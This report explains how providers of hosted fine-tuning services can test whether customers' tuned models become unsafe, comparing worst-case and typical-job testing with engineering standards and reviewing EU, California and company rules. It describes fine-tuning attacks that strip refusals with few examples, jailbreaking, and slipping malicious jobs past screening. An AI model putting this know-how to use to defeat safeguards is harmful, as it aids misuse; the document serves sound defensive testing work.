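With several faults, the expected chance of failure after debug testing is Σ *q_i*(1 − *d_i*)ᵀ. Testers can then face what Frankl and colleagues call the "debugger's nightmare", in which they are good at finding faults that users almost never trigger, so they report a steady stream of successes while the program hardly improves.

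In one of their examples, a program has 20 faults. Users trigger the largest once in 1,000 uses and each of the others once in 10,000. The debug testers divide the inputs into 20 groups, with one fault in each, and spread their tests evenly. A test in the large fault's group finds it 5% of the time, but the testers have almost no chance of finding the small ones.

| Tests run | Chance of failure per use after operational testing | After debug testing |
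|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0029 | 0.0029 |
| 400 | 0.0025 | 0.0023 |
| About 1,318 | 0.0019 | 0.0019 |
| 10,000 | 0.0007 | 0.0019 |

Debug testing works slightly better at first because it finds the large fault sooner. After that it finds nothing more, while operational testing keeps finding small faults. The better method therefore depends on how many tests the developer can run, and the developer can't tell when operational testing overtakes debug testing, because that depends on faults nobody has found yet.

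Good intuition may not be enough to reach a fixed target either. In another example, the program has one large fault and five small ones, and it meets its target if the developers remove either the large fault or all five small ones. Each method gets six tests. Debug testers have a 50% chance of finding each small fault, compared with 0.1% per test for operational testing. They find at least one fault 97% of the time, against 9% for operational testing, but meet the target only 4% of the time, against 6%, because they are unlikely to find all five small faults and they aim only one test at the large one.

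Strigini and Pizza's *Comparing the Effectiveness of Testing Methods in Improving Programs* (1998) extended the comparison to programs of varying quality. Preliminary results from that work, which Frankl and colleagues cite, suggested that a debug tester who does better on average may also get more variable results, and so deliver an unacceptably bad program more often.

For extremely rare faults, operational testing has almost no chance of triggering a failure, so debug testing is the only method that might improve the program. Even if debug testing succeeds, only operational testing can show how reliable the program has become, and showing very high reliability would take an impractical number of tests.

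All of this carries over to fine-tuning if jobs take the place of inputs and a "fix" is a safer default or a new check. The main thing missing from the analysis is severity, since all failures count as equally bad. Suppose one honest job in 100 produces a slightly weakened model, and one job in 100,000 produces a dangerous one that does 10,000 times as much harm. Dangerous models then account for ten times as much expected harm as weakened ones. A random sample of 300 jobs has a 95% chance of producing at least one weakened model and a 0.3% chance of producing a dangerous one. Frankl and colleagues suggest applying their results separately to each level of severity, which here would mean operational testing for the common, mild failures and debug testing for the rare, severe ones.

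### What each standard corresponds to in fine-tuning

The aircraft, reactor and security standards apply fairly directly to testing customer fine-tuning. Dam standards apply less directly because nobody sets limits on the weather, and operational testing of software doesn't look for a worst case.

| Standard | Permitted range | Worst case | Safety margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft structures | Jobs within the service's caps | The most harmful result of known attacks run up to the caps | Running the attacks 50% past the caps |
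| Nuclear accidents | Jobs that the service accepts in normal operation | The most harmful result from a fixed list of attacks | Pessimistic assumptions, such as one check failing during the attack |
| Nuclear security | Jobs that an attacker of stated means could get through | The most harmful model that testers with those means can make | More money, skill or attempts than any known attacker has had |
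| Dams | Every job that anyone could submit, known or not | Known attacks, moved to the provider's model and strengthened | The strengthening or, under the 2024 proposal, a lower accepted probability |
| Software, operational testing | Jobs that customers run, weighted by how often they run them | None, because the result is a failure rate | The gap between the highest plausible failure rate and the rate the provider will accept |

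### Where the comparisons break down

Climate change makes some storms heavier, but storms don't respond to the design of a dam. Attackers, however, look for weaknesses, which undermines both the probabilities in the dam proposal and the arithmetic of software testing. In Frankl and colleagues' model, fixing a fault that causes 0.1% of uses to fail lowers the failure rate by 0.1 percentage points. But if a provider blocks an attack that ten customers were using and eight of them switch to another, it has stopped only two. They may lose little by switching, because the choice of attack made little difference in TamperBench.

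Structural loads are also easier to rank. A wing that carries 150% of the limit load in a steep pull-up should also carry 120%, so one test covers all the smaller loads of that kind. There are several kinds of load, but engineers know from aerodynamics what they are.

Datasets have no such order. Qi and colleagues' ten implicitly harmful examples did almost as much damage to GPT-3.5 Turbo as 100 openly harmful ones, and a service that blocked the larger set could still have let the smaller one through. More training doesn't always make a model more harmful, either. One of the defended models that Zloczower and colleagues attacked became less harmful late in the run as it lost ability. A provider that tests at 150% of its cap should therefore also score earlier checkpoints, since one of them may be the most harmful.

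The third difference is that engineers know the strength of their materials before they build anything. Zipay and colleagues explain that engineers establish these strengths statistically and apply the factor of safety separately. A common standard for critical parts, called A-basis, is a strength that at least 99% of the material will exceed, with 95% confidence. Establishing an A-basis value without assuming how strength varies takes at least 299 samples, for the same reason that a provider needs 299 clean jobs to claim that under 1% fail.

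A dataset has no fixed strength of this kind, because its effect depends on the model, the settings and the seed. The risk scores from Wang, Zhang and colleagues come closest, but they rank examples without predicting when a model will become dangerous. A dataset's measured properties can also mislead. In Wang, Hu and colleagues' experiments, the model at first refused requests from two datasets about equally often, but the datasets had very different effects on its safety.

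US aviation rules accept calculation in place of testing only where experience supports it. By that standard, a provider can't yet base a safety claim about fine-tuning on calculation, and has to train and test the models.

### Which standard fits best?

The design-basis threat is the best of the five standards for testing against malicious customers. It is the only one in which the danger comes from people who choose where to attack, and it doesn't require the provider to estimate how likely an attack is. The provider must also specify the attacker's budget, skill and number of attempts.

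The operational profile fits honest customers better, because they don't search for weaknesses and the provider's own records show what they run. The aircraft standard is useful mainly for caps on training. Decades of safe flying support its safety factor of 1.5, but nobody has comparable experience with fine-tuning, so a provider that borrowed the number would be guessing.

In engineering, "worst case" usually means a severe but bounded case that people have chosen. An airliner doesn't have to survive every storm, and a nuclear plant doesn't have to repel an army. Such limits are reasonable because a wing strong enough for any conceivable gust might be too heavy to fly, and a fine-tuning service that no conceivable attacker could misuse might have to refuse every job. But the choice has to be open to challenge. TEPCO had a calculation that contradicted its design basis three years before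 the tsunami, and the attackers assumed in the US design-basis threat changed little for about two decades. A provider should therefore publish its assumptions about the attacker along with its result, and decide in advance what would make it revise them, such as a new published attack or a more capable base model.

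## What do laws, standards and company policies ask for?

The EU has the most detailed rules on testing AI models against fine-tuning. Providers that sign its Code of Practice agree to match the abilities of people who might misuse a model when testing it, and to test their safeguards against fine-tuning attacks. California requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, but lets them choose the tests. Neither the EU code nor California's law specifically requires a provider to measure how safe ordinary customers' fine-tuned models are.

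| Text | Does it cover fine-tuning by customers? | Does it name an attacker or an expected use? | Does it bind? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Not by name, but it requires adversarial testing of the most advanced models | No | Yes, with fines since August 2026 |
| EU Code of Practice, Safety and Security chapter | It names fine-tuning attacks, but not hosted services | Both | No, but signing is one way to show compliance with the Act |
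| European Commission's guidelines on the Act | Yes, on when a customer becomes a provider | No | No, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them |
| California's SB 53 | Partly, because "deploying" a model includes offering it for modification | No | Yes, with civil penalties |

### The EU AI Act

The Act's strictest testing duties apply to providers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", which roughly means the most advanced models. The European Commission presumes that a model is in this group if training it took more than 10²⁵ operations (individual calculations). According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, the provider must evaluate such a model with state-of-the-art tools and carry out adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave.

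Recital 114 of the EU AI Act's preamble says evaluation should take place "in particular" before a model first goes on the market. But a provider may open fine-tuning only after launch, as Google did with Gemini 3.8 Flash, so a test at launch could miss what customers can later do with the model.

These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Its AI Office can demand documents and access to a model, and order a provider to reduce risks. The law firm Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The AI Office can also ask a provider to withdraw a model, though it prefers to start with technical discussions, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*.

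Providers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models that were on the EU market before August 2025 into compliance. This includes GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, but OpenAI will retire both in January 2027, so the deadline will come too late to affect their fine-tuning on OpenAI's own service. Gemini 3.8 Flash has no grace period, but the testing duties apply to it only if it counts as a model with systemic risk.

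### What the Code of Practice adds

The Code, written by independent experts, is a voluntary guide to complying with the Act. Amazon, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed it, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. For companies that sign, the Commission mainly checks whether they keep to the Code. Other companies have to show in some other way that they comply with the Act, and may face more requests for information.

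The Code's rules on testing concern "elicitation", which means technical work to bring out everything a model can do. The appendices, reproduced online in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, list fine-tuning as one way to do this. At a minimum, testers must match both the elicitation abilities of the misuse actors in the provider's risk scenarios and the context in which the provider expects people to use the model.

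The first standard describes a worst-case test against an attacker with specified resources. The second is mainly about tools, although it sounds like typical-job testing. For example, if customers will connect a model to a terminal where it can run code, the testers should give it a terminal too. A provider could do this without looking at any customer's fine-tuning job.

The Code lets each provider define the misuse actors, so two companies could assume very different attackers and both comply. It is much more specific about outsiders who might steal a model's weights, describing them as roughly equivalent to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on the operation. A provider could describe malicious fine-tuners similarly, and the €1 million budget would be close to the one OpenAI assumed for its gpt-oss attacker.

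Providers must also test their safeguards. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) requires safeguards to be robust enough under "adversarial pressure (e.g. fine-tuning attacks or jailbreaking)". Jailbreaking means using prompts to get past a model's refusals. The more a provider relies on a safeguard to call a risk acceptable, the more thoroughly it must test that safeguard. Its testers must have access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards, such as one trained to be helpful without refusing.

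The provider then reports to the AI Office on the risks both with safeguards in place and with the model's abilities fully drawn out. For a hosted fine-tuning service, this is close to running a worst-case test twice, with screening on and with it off. The Code doesn't mention screening of fine-tuning jobs, but the duty to test safeguards seems to apply if a provider relies on screening to keep a risk acceptable.

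The Code also requires providers to keep a safety margin that accounts for tests that failed to bring out a model's full abilities, later improvements in those abilities, and attackers who get around the safeguards. It sets no figure for the margin, such as the factor of 1.5 used for aircraft. It gives at least 20 business days as an appropriate length of time for most evaluations.

### Does opening a fine-tuning service require a new assessment?

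A provider that has signed the Code must update its report to the AI Office if something materially undermines its reasons for calling a model's risks acceptable. The Code's examples include further training and access to new tools. The provider must finish a full new risk assessment before it puts a deliberate change of this kind on the market.

If a provider assessed a model on the assumption that customers could only send it prompts, letting them fine-tune it would probably require a new assessment, because they could then remove its refusals. Removing a data check might require one too. Doubling the maximum file size probably would not, if the worst-case test had already used more data than the new limit allows. These are interpretations, since the Code doesn't discuss any of these cases.

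The Code relaxes some duties for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one the provider has already assessed. For example, the provider doesn't need outside evaluators. To qualify, the model must score no higher than the earlier one, apart from minor differences, on tests of general and dangerous abilities, and the provider must have no other reason to think it is riskier. Many models open to fine-tuning are older or smaller than the best ones, so they could qualify. But those scores show little about how easily customers could remove the model's refusals, so a provider should not rely on them alone when it opens a fine-tuning service.

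### What the Code leaves out

The Code is about systemic risks, and every signatory must assess four of them: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; large-scale cyberattacks; loss of human control over a model; and large-scale manipulation. A shop's chatbot that became abusive after fine-tuning would be a problem for the shop and its customers, but probably not a systemic risk.

The duty to monitor models after release comes closest to typical-job testing. The Code suggests collecting user feedback, providing forms for reporting incidents, and analysing logs in ways that protect privacy. A provider could use some of this data to estimate how many customers' models have become less safe. But the monitoring is meant to show whether a systemic risk has become unacceptable, and a provider could do that without making such an estimate.

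A newer EU rule covers a more common kind of misuse. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) describes a ban on AI systems that create child sexual abuse material, or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban also stops providers from putting systems on the market without reasonable measures to prevent such use. Providers had until 2 December 2026 to comply. A company that lets customers fine-tune an image model therefore has a strong reason to test whether fine-tuning defeats its safeguards.

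### When a customer becomes a provider

A company that fine-tunes someone else's model could in principle take on a model provider's legal duties. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat the company as the provider of the modified model only if it has significantly changed the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The rough test is whether the modification used more than a third of the computing that went into training the original.

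Customers often don't know how much computing it took to train the original model. If they can't estimate it, and the original is a model with systemic risk, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token, so the 3-million-token job in the earlier cost example would take about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ operations on a hypothetical model that uses a trillion parameters for every token. Reaching the threshold would take about 185,000 times as much training.

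The computing power used for fine-tuning is a poor guide to how much it changes a model's safety, since Qi and colleagues removed most refusals with ten examples. The Commission's underlying criterion includes a significant change in systemic risk, so a small but malicious job could arguably meet it. But the Commission expects few modifications to qualify at present.

In practice, the duties will therefore nearly always stay with the company that made the model. A footnote in the guidelines on fine-tuning through a hosted service also suggests this. It says that control of the weights, which the provider keeps, may be an important factor in deciding who modified the model. This seems sensible, because only the provider can screen jobs across all customers or run a worst-case test on the service.

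The guidelines are not legally binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can authoritatively interpret the Act. A customer can also have duties because of what it builds. For example, a company that fine-tunes a model to rank job applicants and sells the result may be the provider of a "high-risk" AI system. Most of the rules for such systems will apply from December 2027. The rules focus on the system's intended purpose, which the provider of the base model may know little about.

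### California and New York

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to developers of "frontier models", defined as models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU threshold. Most of its duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Some older and smaller models that customers can fine-tune may fall below the computing threshold.

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. The law's text, listed in the AGORA database of AI laws as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, committing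 certain crimes or cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

SB 53 defines deploying a model as making it available to others for "use, modification, copying, or combination with other software", so offering a frontier model for fine-tuning counts as deployment. A large developer must publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results before or when it deploys a new model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. It must also explain in its framework how it decides whether a modification is substantial. The developer therefore has a lot of discretion over whether opening an existing model to fine-tuning requires a new report.

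SB 53 also limits one version of the argument that attackers could use open-weight models instead. It excludes the risk from information that people can already get in a similar form, but only if the source isn't a foundation model (a general-purpose AI model). A developer could therefore cite a textbook, but not an open-weight model that gives the same answers. The EU Code does allow a comparison with open-weight models on the risk of theft, exempting a model from its security rules if an open-weight model is more capable.

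An earlier Californian bill, SB 1047, addressed later modifications more directly. According to a California Assembly committee analysis, one version would have treated a fine-tuned model as a new covered model if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations. That is 30% of the bill's threshold for original models, close to the one-third test the EU later adopted. The bill's final version would also have required the original developer to take reasonable care to stop models with less fine-tuning from causing severe harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in 2024. SB 53 is "much narrower" and relies on transparency, according to a later Assembly analysis.

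New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, also targets large developers of frontier models. While SB 53 was still a bill, MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* compared the two proposals and found that New York's had a dollar threshold as well as a computing threshold.

### Guidance from NIST

NIST, the US standards agency, has drafted voluntary guidance about deliberate misuse. *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (AI 800-1, 2025) is the second public draft from NIST's U.S. AI Safety Institute, which has since become CAISI. NIST says it covers ways to identify, measure and reduce risks to public safety, and that a new appendix reviews methods for evaluating models. NIST does not appear to have published a final version.

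NIST guidance on fine-tuning attacks could still have some legal effect, because SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they incorporate national standards and industry best practices into their frameworks. A developer would find it harder to explain ignoring final guidance than ignoring a draft.

### What companies say they will test

The large AI companies' own frameworks are mainly about how dangerous a model could be in the hands of someone who gets the most out of it. In their 2025 editions, they dealt with refusals and fine-tuning in different ways:

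- **OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*** called for tests on a version of the model that almost never refuses for safety reasons. Testers were to match their methods to the access that attackers would have, for example by fine-tuning the model if OpenAI planned to release the weights.
- **Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy** assumed that attackers might jailbreak a model or steal it. It called for tests without safety training that could hide dangerous abilities, and for at least basic fine-tuning to reduce refusals and improve the use of tools.
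- **Microsoft's Frontier Governance Framework** included fine-tuning a model to improve the dangerous ability being tested, with resources based on what the relevant attackers would have.
- **Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework** was less specific. It aimed to give models suitable supporting software and other enhancements during tests.
- **Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework** separated tests of a model's maximum dangerous ability from tests of its safeguards.

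Companies revise these documents often, so the current versions may differ from those described here. SB 53 requires a large developer that materially changes its framework to publish the new version and the reasons for the change within 30 days.

If testers should match attackers' access, as OpenAI's 2025 wording suggests, then testers of a hosted fine-tuning service should fine-tune the model as far as the service's limits allow, and use reinforcement training if customers can.

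### What companies disclose

Results published so far cover base models more than fine-tuning services. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compared what eight AI companies had reported with the EU Code's standard for elicitation. It noted that Anthropic had varied how much computing Claude Sonnet 4.5 could use to answer. The company used flexible limits on the length of the model's work in cyber tests and gave it five attempts at some questions about weapons. These methods help testers find the model's best performance, but they don't show what further training could add.

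OpenAI's gpt-oss tests are the clearest published example of a company training its own model to be dangerous, but they covered only two of the three risk categories OpenAI tracks. For the third, AI self-improvement, OpenAI relied on tests of the ordinary model.

Published worst-case tests of hosted services are lacking, but providers may have run some without publishing them. Under the EU Code, the provider sends its detailed report to the AI Office and has to publish a summary only where that is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. The summary can leave out details that would weaken the provider's safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. SB 53 similarly lets developers remove trade secrets and security details from what they publish, as long as they describe what kind of information they removed and why.

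Some of this secrecy is justified, because a full account of a successful attack would help people repeat it. But a provider could safely publish the budget and number of attempts it assumed, whether screening was on, and whether the worst model crossed its danger threshold. It could usually publish the threshold too, though OpenAI did not share its own even with METR. Without these details, customers and researchers can't tell whether a provider tested its fine-tuning service or only the model behind it.

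## When should a provider use each approach, and how can they be combined?

A provider should run a worst-case test when a single fine-tuned model could do serious damage before anyone could stop it, and a typical-job test when small harms add up across many customers. Most hosted fine-tuning services carry both kinds of risk and need both tests. But if the base model is already dangerous without its refusals, searching for the worst fine-tuning job adds little, and the provider should test its screening and access limits instead.

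### The case for worst-case testing

A single tuned model may be enough to cause the most severe harms, for example by giving a group effective help with a biological weapon, even if 99,999 others refuse. Attackers also look for weak points, so a provider can't assume that a rare route to a dangerous model will stay rare.

If a well-funded team tries to make a model harmful through fine-tuning and finds that it stays safe, that result also applies to weaker attackers. It applies to careless customers too, but only for the harm that the team measured. For example, a model that is no help to someone building a weapon can still insult a shop's customers.

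The main objection to worst-case testing is that testers can't prove they have found the most a model can do. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) argues that there is no principled way to tell, because more training or better tools might let the model succeed at tasks it had failed. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) points out that fine-tuning can fall short, because the example answers may suit the model badly or the training may not carry over to new tasks. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) says testers should try as hard as a motivated bad actor would, but accepts that there is no clear point at which they have done enough.

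A provider can accept this uncertainty if it doesn't treat the test result as a maximum. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) recommends treating results as lower bounds and keeping a conservative safety margin. For misuse, testers also only need to consider what people could get out of the model, not its full potential. A provider that hosts the model can still change its limits if it learns of a better attack.

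Another objection is that experts might spend six weeks finding a worst-case job that no customer would ever submit. How much this matters depends on how hard the job was to find. In TamperBench, Hossain and colleagues report the average score across malicious attacks alongside the maximum, partly to show how much an attacker might need to search. If most attacks score nearly as high as the worst one, many people could make a similar model, but if only one attempt in 60 comes close, an attacker would need skill or luck.

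Worst-case testing can also block useful services. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) warn in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* that overly conservative tests risk "crying wolf" and burdening companies unnecessarily. Pessimistic assumptions multiply, so a provider that doubles its estimates of the number of attackers, their chance of success and the damage each could do will overstate the expected harm eightfold. The provider can reduce the burden on honest customers by capping training or vetting some users instead of closing the service, but it should still make each assumption as realistic as it can and then add a single, explicit safety margin.

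### The case for typical-job testing

Typical-job testing can find harm that is too rare for any one customer to notice. Suppose a provider hosts 40,000 customer-service bots that each answer 10,000 messages a month, and fine-tuning raises the rate of harmful replies from 1 to 3 in 100,000. Each bot would give one extra harmful reply about every five months, but together they would give 8,000 extra a month. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, by Kathleen Fraser's team, says that most well-intentioned developers probably don't know that fine-tuning has made their models less safe.

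It also helps a provider choose default settings and defences. Hossain and colleagues tested a version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with a defence called CRL. After harmless training, its average harm score was 0.26, compared with 0.35 for the undefended model. After malicious training, both averaged 0.85. A provider that looked only at attacks would reject CRL as useless, although it might protect honest customers. (The harmless runs used a search for the most harmful settings, so the benefit at ordinary settings could be different.)

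To measure the effect of fine-tuning, the provider should compare each tuned model with the base model on the same requests. If the base model fails on four requests out of 100 and the tuned model fails on those four and two more, the customer's training accounts for the two additional failures. *Beyond Average Safety* also measures safety relative to the base model, and proves that a model can stay within a limit on its average loss of safety while getting worse on a substantial share of individual prompts. The provider should therefore check which requests got worse as well as the average.

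A provider learns almost nothing about rare malicious jobs from typical-job testing, however large the sample. The provider still has a reason to test ordinary jobs, because customers' users are exposed to unsafe models regardless of what attackers do. But it can't use the results as evidence that the service resists attack.

### A rule for choosing

In *low stakes alignment*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano calls a situation low-stakes if no small number of an AI system's decisions matters much, so that only its average behaviour over a long period is important. Formally, *ρ* is the most damage a single decision can do, and *k* is the number of decisions the system makes before retraining can correct it. The stakes are low if *ρk*, the damage possible before a correction, is small compared with everything at stake.

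The same idea works for fine-tuning jobs. Let *ρ* be the most harm that one tuned model could do, and *k* the number of harmful models that customers could make before the provider notices and responds. If each harmful model can do at most $5,000 of damage and 20 could appear before the provider fixes a default setting, the total damage is at most *ρk* = $100,000. For models that help with a weapon, *ρ* could be billions of dollars, and the damage could be unacceptable even with *k* = 1.

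A provider should therefore run a worst-case test if *ρk* is more than it can accept. It should run a typical-job test if each job's harm is tolerable but the total might not be. If both conditions hold, it needs both tests.

| | Many customer-service bots, each slightly less safe | One model that gives serious help with a weapon |
|---|---|---|
| Severity of one case | An offensive or harmful reply | Possibly many deaths |
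| Reversibility | The shop can apologise and the provider can retrain the model | Nobody can undo an attack |
| Number of attempts | Unimportant, because nobody is trying to cause harm | Important, because repeated attempts make an unlikely success likely |
| Does harm add up across jobs? | Yes, to 8,000 extra harmful replies a month | It can, but one success is enough |
| Test to run first | Typical-job | Worst-case |

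The number of attempts alone can change which approach a provider should use. If a malicious job has a 1% chance of producing a dangerous model, an attacker will probably fail on a single attempt but has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 independent attempts.

The EU's Code of Practice uses similar features to identify systemic risks, though not to choose between tests. The Code's list, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces online, includes whether a risk is hard to reverse, outpaces countermeasures, or lets a few people cause disproportionate harm. Those features favour a worst-case test. It also includes whether a risk grows with a model's reach, which favours a typical-job test.

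The total risk can be large even when the stakes of each job are low. Christiano warns that a situation can deteriorate in thousands of small steps, none of which people understand. A provider that relies on typical-job testing still has to keep measuring and be willing to act on slow changes.

### Which jobs cause most of the expected harm?

The total expected harm from a service over a year is

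*N*[(1 − *m*)*h*₁ + *m h*₂],

where

- *N* is the number of jobs in the year;
- *m* is the share of those jobs that are malicious;
- *h*₁ is the average harm from an honest job, including the many that cause none;
- *h*₂ is the average harm from a malicious job, including those that fail or that screening blocks.

Both harms in the formula must be in the same unit. Dollars are a crude measure for deaths, but they make the sums easy to follow. *h*₂ should include only the harm that the service adds. Clymer and colleagues estimate risk by multiplying the expected number of attempts, their chance of success and the damage from each success, then subtract the risk that would exist without the AI system. For example, if a malicious job has a 10% chance of producing a dangerous model, that model raises the attacker's chance of success by one percentage point, and a successful attack does $10 billion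 of damage, *h*₂ is $10 million.

Suppose *N* is 100,000 and *h*₁ is $10. Honest jobs then cause about $1 million of expected harm a year. The table shows what percentage of the total expected harm comes from malicious jobs.

| Malicious jobs | *h*₂ = $1,000 (petty fraud) | *h*₂ = $100,000 (serious cybercrime) | *h*₂ = $10 million (help with a weapon) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.1% | 9% | 91% |
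| 10 in 100,000 | 1% | 50% | 99% |
| 100 in 100,000 | 9% | 91% | 99.9% |

Malicious jobs cause more than half of the expected harm when *h*₂/*h*₁ is greater than (1 − *m*)/*m*. If one job in 10,000 is malicious, a malicious job has to do more than 9,999 times as much harm as an honest one for this to be true.

No one has published a value of *m* for a real service, but the choice of test often doesn't depend on it. Honest jobs cause most of the harm in every row of the petty-fraud column, and malicious jobs cause most of it in every row of the weapon column. The choice changes with *m* only for serious cybercrime, so that is where a provider would gain most from estimating how many malicious jobs it receives.

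The provider should also consider how much harm each test could help prevent. If a typical-job test leads to a safer default that halves *h*₁, the change saves about $500,000 a year, whatever attackers do. If there are 100 petty fraudsters and a worst-case test leads to a limit that stops half of them, the limit saves $50,000, which is less than an expert team costs. If there is a single would-be weapon-maker instead, halving the expected harm saves $5 million.

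Two problems with this calculation favour worst-case testing. First, *m* can change quickly. If someone publishes a working attack and the number of malicious jobs rises from 1 to 100, the expected harm from weapons rises from $10 million to $1 billion, while a sample of ordinary jobs might look the same as before. Second, the calculation gives the same weight to $1 million of small, recoverable losses as to a 1-in-10,000 chance of a $10 billion disaster. Most people would pay more to avoid the disaster, and the rule based on *ρk* can account for that preference.

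### When the base model is already dangerous

Providers run a worst-case test to find out whether customers could push a model over the danger threshold. If the base model without its refusals is already over that threshold, the provider can assume customers could do this, because a few examples may be enough to remove the refusals. OpenAI's Astra, which met the company's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, would be in this position if OpenAI let customers train it. Safety would then depend on whether screening and access limits work.

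Clymer and colleagues work through a similar case, in which a hypothetical developer's model could help novices cause large-scale harm. The developer can't argue that the model is incapable, so it argues that safeguards make misuse too slow and difficult. Paid testers try to get answers to a set of harmful requests, and the developer records how many answers each tester gets in a given time. For each ban a tester would have received, the developer adds time to their record instead of interrupting their work with a real ban. A separate team measures how hard it is to get a new account. The developer then estimates how many real attackers would put in that much time, and how often they would succeed.

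Fine-tuning could make an attacker's work much quicker than prompting alone. Suppose an attacker needs 200 answers and has to spend an hour trying different prompts to get each one, for a total of 200 hours. If the attacker can get a malicious fine-tuning job through screening in 40 hours, the tuned model may answer all 200 requests with no further effort. After that, the provider can stop the attacker only by noticing how they use the model.

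The provider may therefore have to respond faster than in Clymer and colleagues' example, which allows a month. A month was fast enough in their simulation, which used illustrative figures, because the risk took three months to reach the threshold after the safeguards suddenly stopped working. A month would be too slow if an attacker could cause large-scale harm within days. Clymer and colleagues also say this kind of argument is hard to make when a few requests are enough to cause the harm.

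The provider should have its testers try to get dangerous jobs past its checks. A check on finished models has to cover more than whether they refuse harmful requests. Egler and colleagues told their auditing agent to consider whether a model's harmful answers were specific and convincing enough to cause real harm, whether the model also responded harmfully to harmless requests, and whether the bad behaviour spread beyond one subject. If testers keep getting dangerous jobs through, the provider can restrict fine-tuning to vetted customers, offer a weaker model or keep the service closed.

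A search for the worst job may still be worthwhile for other harms. A model can be over the threshold for cybersecurity and well below the one for biology, and the provider would need to know whether training could bring it up to the biology threshold.

### A combined procedure

Suppose a company called Harbour wants to let customers fine-tune a mid-sized language model. The company and all its figures are invented.

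Harbour first sets limits on customer fine-tuning. Customers can use only supervised training, with up to 20,000 examples, up to three passes over the data and a learning rate between half and twice the default. They can't train a model they have already tuned. Each account can run one job a week.

It then defines the attacker it will test against, as nuclear regulators do with a design-basis threat. Harbour assumes a team of two machine-learning engineers and a security specialist who have $100,000, six weeks and ten accounts. They can run 60 jobs in all, and they know what the screening looks for.

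Harbour also sets the danger threshold before testing begins. Its harm score is the share of 200 expert-written hacking tasks that a model completes, and the threshold is 0.40. METR says a developer should ideally publish its thresholds and not change them for each new model, or at least share any changes with the public or outside reviewers before a test. Otherwise, a company could decide what counts as dangerous after seeing the score.

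The margin is 0.15, so no tuned model may score above 0.25. With 200 tasks, the standard error at that score is about 0.03, and Harbour sets aside 0.06 of the margin for measurement error. The remaining 0.09 allows for attackers who do better than the testers. That figure is a judgement, but there is good reason not to make it tiny. A review cited by Hossain and colleagues found that studies of defences often report resistance to thousands of harmful training steps, while independent testers have confirmed only several hundred.

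Before paying for a search, Harbour tests the base model with its refusals removed. The model scores 0.15, so a search could show whether training adds enough ability to matter.

The testers first search with screening off. Their worst job scores 0.36 during the search and 0.34 on new tasks. That is below the danger threshold but above Harbour's limit of 0.25. Screening doesn't catch this job, because its training data looks like an ordinary security course and passes every check.

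Harbour therefore cuts the maximum dataset size from 20,000 examples to 2,000. A different dataset might be more effective under the new limit, so the testers search again rather than just rerunning the worst job with fewer examples. This time the worst model scores 0.22 on new tasks, and Harbour opens the service as a preview.

In an earlier trial, 12% of customers had used more than 2,000 examples. Such customers can apply for the old limit after Harbour checks who they are and what they are building. The EU Code lists limiting access to vetted users as one possible safeguard. But a vetted customer could still make the model that scored 0.34, so Harbour is relying on its vetting and has to test the vetting too.

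Next, Harbour samples ordinary jobs. It picks 300 preview customers at random and compares one model from each with the base model on a refusal test. Four models fail. Three of them were trained on very small datasets at the default learning rate, so Harbour lowers the default for datasets of that size. It then tests 299 new jobs from different customers, and none fails.

After that, Harbour monitors the service and retests when something relevant changes:

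- A new base model or training method requires both tests in full.
- A looser limit requires a new worst-case search up to that limit.
- A new default setting requires a new sample of ordinary jobs.
- A newly published attack requires the testers to try it, along with variations on it.
- A change to the screening, or the discovery of a malicious job that got through, requires a new attack on the checks.
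- A failure rate above 1% in the quarterly sample requires Harbour to find the cause and change the defaults if they are to blame.

If Harbour had signed the EU Code and its model counted as posing systemic risk, it would need a similar list anyway. Such providers must tell the AI Office which foreseeable conditions would undermine their reasons for calling a risk acceptable. They must also update their reports on their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions, such as when the model hasn't changed.

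Some retesting should be continuous. Clymer and colleagues recommend that testers keep looking for weaknesses after launch, including on social media and black markets, and that the developer pay outsiders who report them.

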